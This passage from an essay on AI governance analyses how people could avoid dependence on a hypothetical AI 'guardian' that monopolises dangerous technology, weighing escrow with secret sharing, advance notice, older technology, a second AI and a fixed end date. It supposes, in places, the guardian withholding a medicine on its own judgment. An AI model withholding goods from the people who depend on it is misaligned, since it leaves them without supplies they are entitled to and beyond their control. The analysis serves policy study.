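### Plans held by a third party

In technology escrow, a supplier deposits its plans with a third party, which releases them if an agreed event occurs. Companies often arrange this for software they depend on, so that they receive the source code if the developer goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the software. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, requires many of the companies that run address endings to deposit their records in escrow. In December 2017 the company that ran the ending .wed could no longer do so properly, and ICANN handed the job to a British company, Nominet, on an emergency basis.

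Nominet could take over because it already ran address registries. Plans for the guardian's component might be useless to people who did not understand them. A deposit can also leave out something nobody knew was important, as happened with the impurity in Fogbank. Engineers could find such gaps by building the component from the plans in advance, but then they would know the secret.

Mathematics offers a way to make a deposit safer while nobody needs it. Adi Shamir's secret-sharing method (1979) turns the secret into a number s and hides it in a curve:

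f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Here a and b are random numbers. Each of five holders receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal s, but two points fit every possible value of s equally well, so two holders learn nothing, however much computing power they have. (The real method uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, but the principle is the same.)

Suppose each of five holders has a 1 per cent chance of suffering a theft each year. If each held a complete copy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 per cent a year. If each instead held a share, and three shares were needed to open the deposit, the chance of thieves obtaining three in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. If each holder also had a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to help in an emergency, the chance of having too few holders to open the deposit would be less than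 1 per cent.

If nobody ever replaced the shares, however, thieves would have about a 31 per cent chance of collecting three within 50 years. The holders can prevent this by regularly issuing new shares that make the old ones useless. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, which would not be true if all five holders used the same kind of safe.

Secret sharing protects the plans only until the holders open them. People would then have the biology behind the plague during an emergency, when the guardian may be unable to stop anyone from using it. The holders would also face the problem Goldschmidt raised about the fuel bank. If deliveries slowed, they would have to decide whether the guardian had broken down, was withholding the medicine for a good reason, or was about to resume deliveries, and a year of arguing would use up half the stock.

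Escrow would reduce all four risks if it worked. It would reduce lock-in because customers could threaten to open the plans and leave. But a guardian would have good reason to resist letting customers open the plans in a dispute over terms. If customers could open them only after a complete breakdown, the knowledge would be safer, but customers would gain no bargaining power.

### Notice and older methods

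A promise of long notice is a small burden on a guardian and would prevent some of the harm when it retires a product. It would not protect against breakdowns or attacks. It also helps only if customers use the time, and most of the software developers in Kim's study changed models only after the old one was gone. In the medicine example, customers could use three years' notice only by starting the research that the guardian exists to prevent, unless the guardian taught a few of them under supervision.

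Notice would be hardest to give when it mattered most. Suppose the guardian learned that a chemist could work backwards from the medicine to the plague. If it then announced that it would withdraw the medicine in three years, every chemist would know where to look.

Keeping an older technology in use avoids this problem, because people already know how it works. If some factories still made the drug that keeps four in five patients alive, one patient in five would die during the three-year gap, instead of nearly all of them. But someone would have to pay for an inferior drug that hardly anyone wanted in normal times, and train people to make it.

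Governments often lose interest in such backups. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio beacons for navigation, because nearly everyone had moved to GPS. Congress passed a law in 2018 calling for a new land-based backup for GPS time signals within two years, if money was available, but nobody had built it by the deadline.

Older technology is also a weak defence against new dangers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a country's older AI models as "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have better ones. They add that reaching a fixed level of AI gets cheaper every year. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Costs fall partly because researchers publish and companies compete. If a guardian kept its methods secret, the older technology would not improve in this way and would fall further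 behind the guardian's products.

### A second AI

The most effective remedy would be a second AI that could make the guardian's products. Customers could rely on it if the guardian broke down, or switch to it if they wanted to leave. Whether it would also make people safer overall depends on how the risk of failures compares with the risk of leaks, as the calculation for one and two providers showed.

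The two systems would also have to fail separately. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently do so. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program from one specification, without consulting one another, and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than would happen by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Two AIs that learned from the same human writings might share mistakes for similar reasons. But the students were solving a small, well-defined problem, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes two very different AIs would share.

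A second AI would help less against a refusal on principle. If both systems meant well and had the same evidence that a medicine was dangerous, both would probably withhold it. Customers would gain an alternative only if the two systems sometimes disagreed, and customers could then take a dangerous request to whichever system was more willing.

Building a second AI as a backup would conflict with the guardian's job of preventing dangerous technology, because another AI with the same abilities would be one of the most dangerous technologies there is. A backup built by the guardian would share more of its faults than one built by people. But if people built it, they would have to establish that both systems could be trusted, probably before the first one took over.

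One compromise would be to build the second AI but leave it switched off, with no record of the guardian's discoveries. A thief couldn't copy the discoveries from it, but could steal the whole system and have it rediscover them. Once switched on, it would need time to catch up, though it could probably work much faster than human scientists. Engineers would have to test it to learn how well it worked before an emergency, and tests on realistic problems might produce the knowledge they were trying to avoid.

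### The conflict between backup and secrecy

Escrow and second sources reduce dependence on one supplier by putting the ability to make a product in more places. Releasing only the products makes people safer by limiting who has that ability, so for hazardous goods, much of what protects against losing the supplier also makes dangerous knowledge more likely to spread. Stocks, spares and durable machines avoid this conflict because people can use them without knowing how to make them, provided nobody can work out how from the products themselves.

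A two-year stockpile of doses is enough if the guardian is out of action for eighteen months. But if the guardian never returns, people must rediscover the science before the doses run out or get it from somebody who kept it. Remedies that keep the science secret therefore work well against temporary interruptions but poorly against permanent ones, which are much worse.

Planners could reduce the conflict by separating what people need to make a product from what they need to misuse it. Engineers might be able to build the component from instructions that never mentioned the biology. This would be easier for some products than for others, and even where it works, people following instructions they do not understand cannot adapt them when an ingredient changes. Barnard and colleagues faced a similar choice. They wanted the Authority to reserve for itself only the activities that security required,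 and to keep moving the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge changed.

Their rule, applied to a guardian, would allow full disclosure and competing producers for most goods, escrow for products whose recipes are only moderately dangerous, and stockpiles alone for the few whose recipes could be used to kill millions. No remedy in the table protects people who rely on those few products from a permanent loss without spreading the recipes.

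### A guardian with an end date

Some of these problems would be smaller if the arrangement were temporary. If the guardian had a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently in any year, the chance of failure would be about 87 per cent over Goertzel's limit of 200 years, but about 26 per cent over 30 years. After 30 years, many scientists who worked before the guardian took over would still be alive to teach others. A firm end date would also give universities a reason to keep training biologists and governments a reason to keep old factories.

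A temporary monopoly could give people time to make the dangerous knowledge less dangerous. In the medicine example, people could use the guardian's term to develop vaccines, air filters and early-warning systems that would stop the plague. The guardian could then safely publish the biology. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar argument about today's AI. It accepts that restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos model may have been right for a time, but argues that other models will soon have the same abilities, so the lasting solution is to repair the computer systems they could attack.

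However, some dangers may have no defence. Instructions for making a plague, for example, would be just as deadly at the end of the period as at the start. If the end date were known, people with bad intentions would also know how long to wait.

The deadline could itself be dangerous, because it would cut off supplies to customers who were not ready. If people needed five years to learn to make the medicine and had two years of stock, the guardian would have to start teaching them at least three years before it stopped deliveries. With thousands of products to hand over and a limited number of engineers, it might have to start decades earlier, and the knowledge would then be secret for only a small part of a 30-year term.

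Temporary powers also tend to last. Several surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and they lapsed only in 2020. Customers who still depended on a guardian would have a much stronger reason to renew its powers than Congress had, and the people directing the guardian might encourage them. An arrangement that continued unless somebody ended it could easily become permanent, but if renewal required a large majority, a political deadlock could cut off the medicine or release the biology before anyone was ready.

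The guardian could hand over different fields on different dates, so that the whole transition would not depend on a single day. For example, it could hand over a moderately hazardous field after ten years. If human scientists could not run that field on their own, people would find out while the guardian was still working and able to help.
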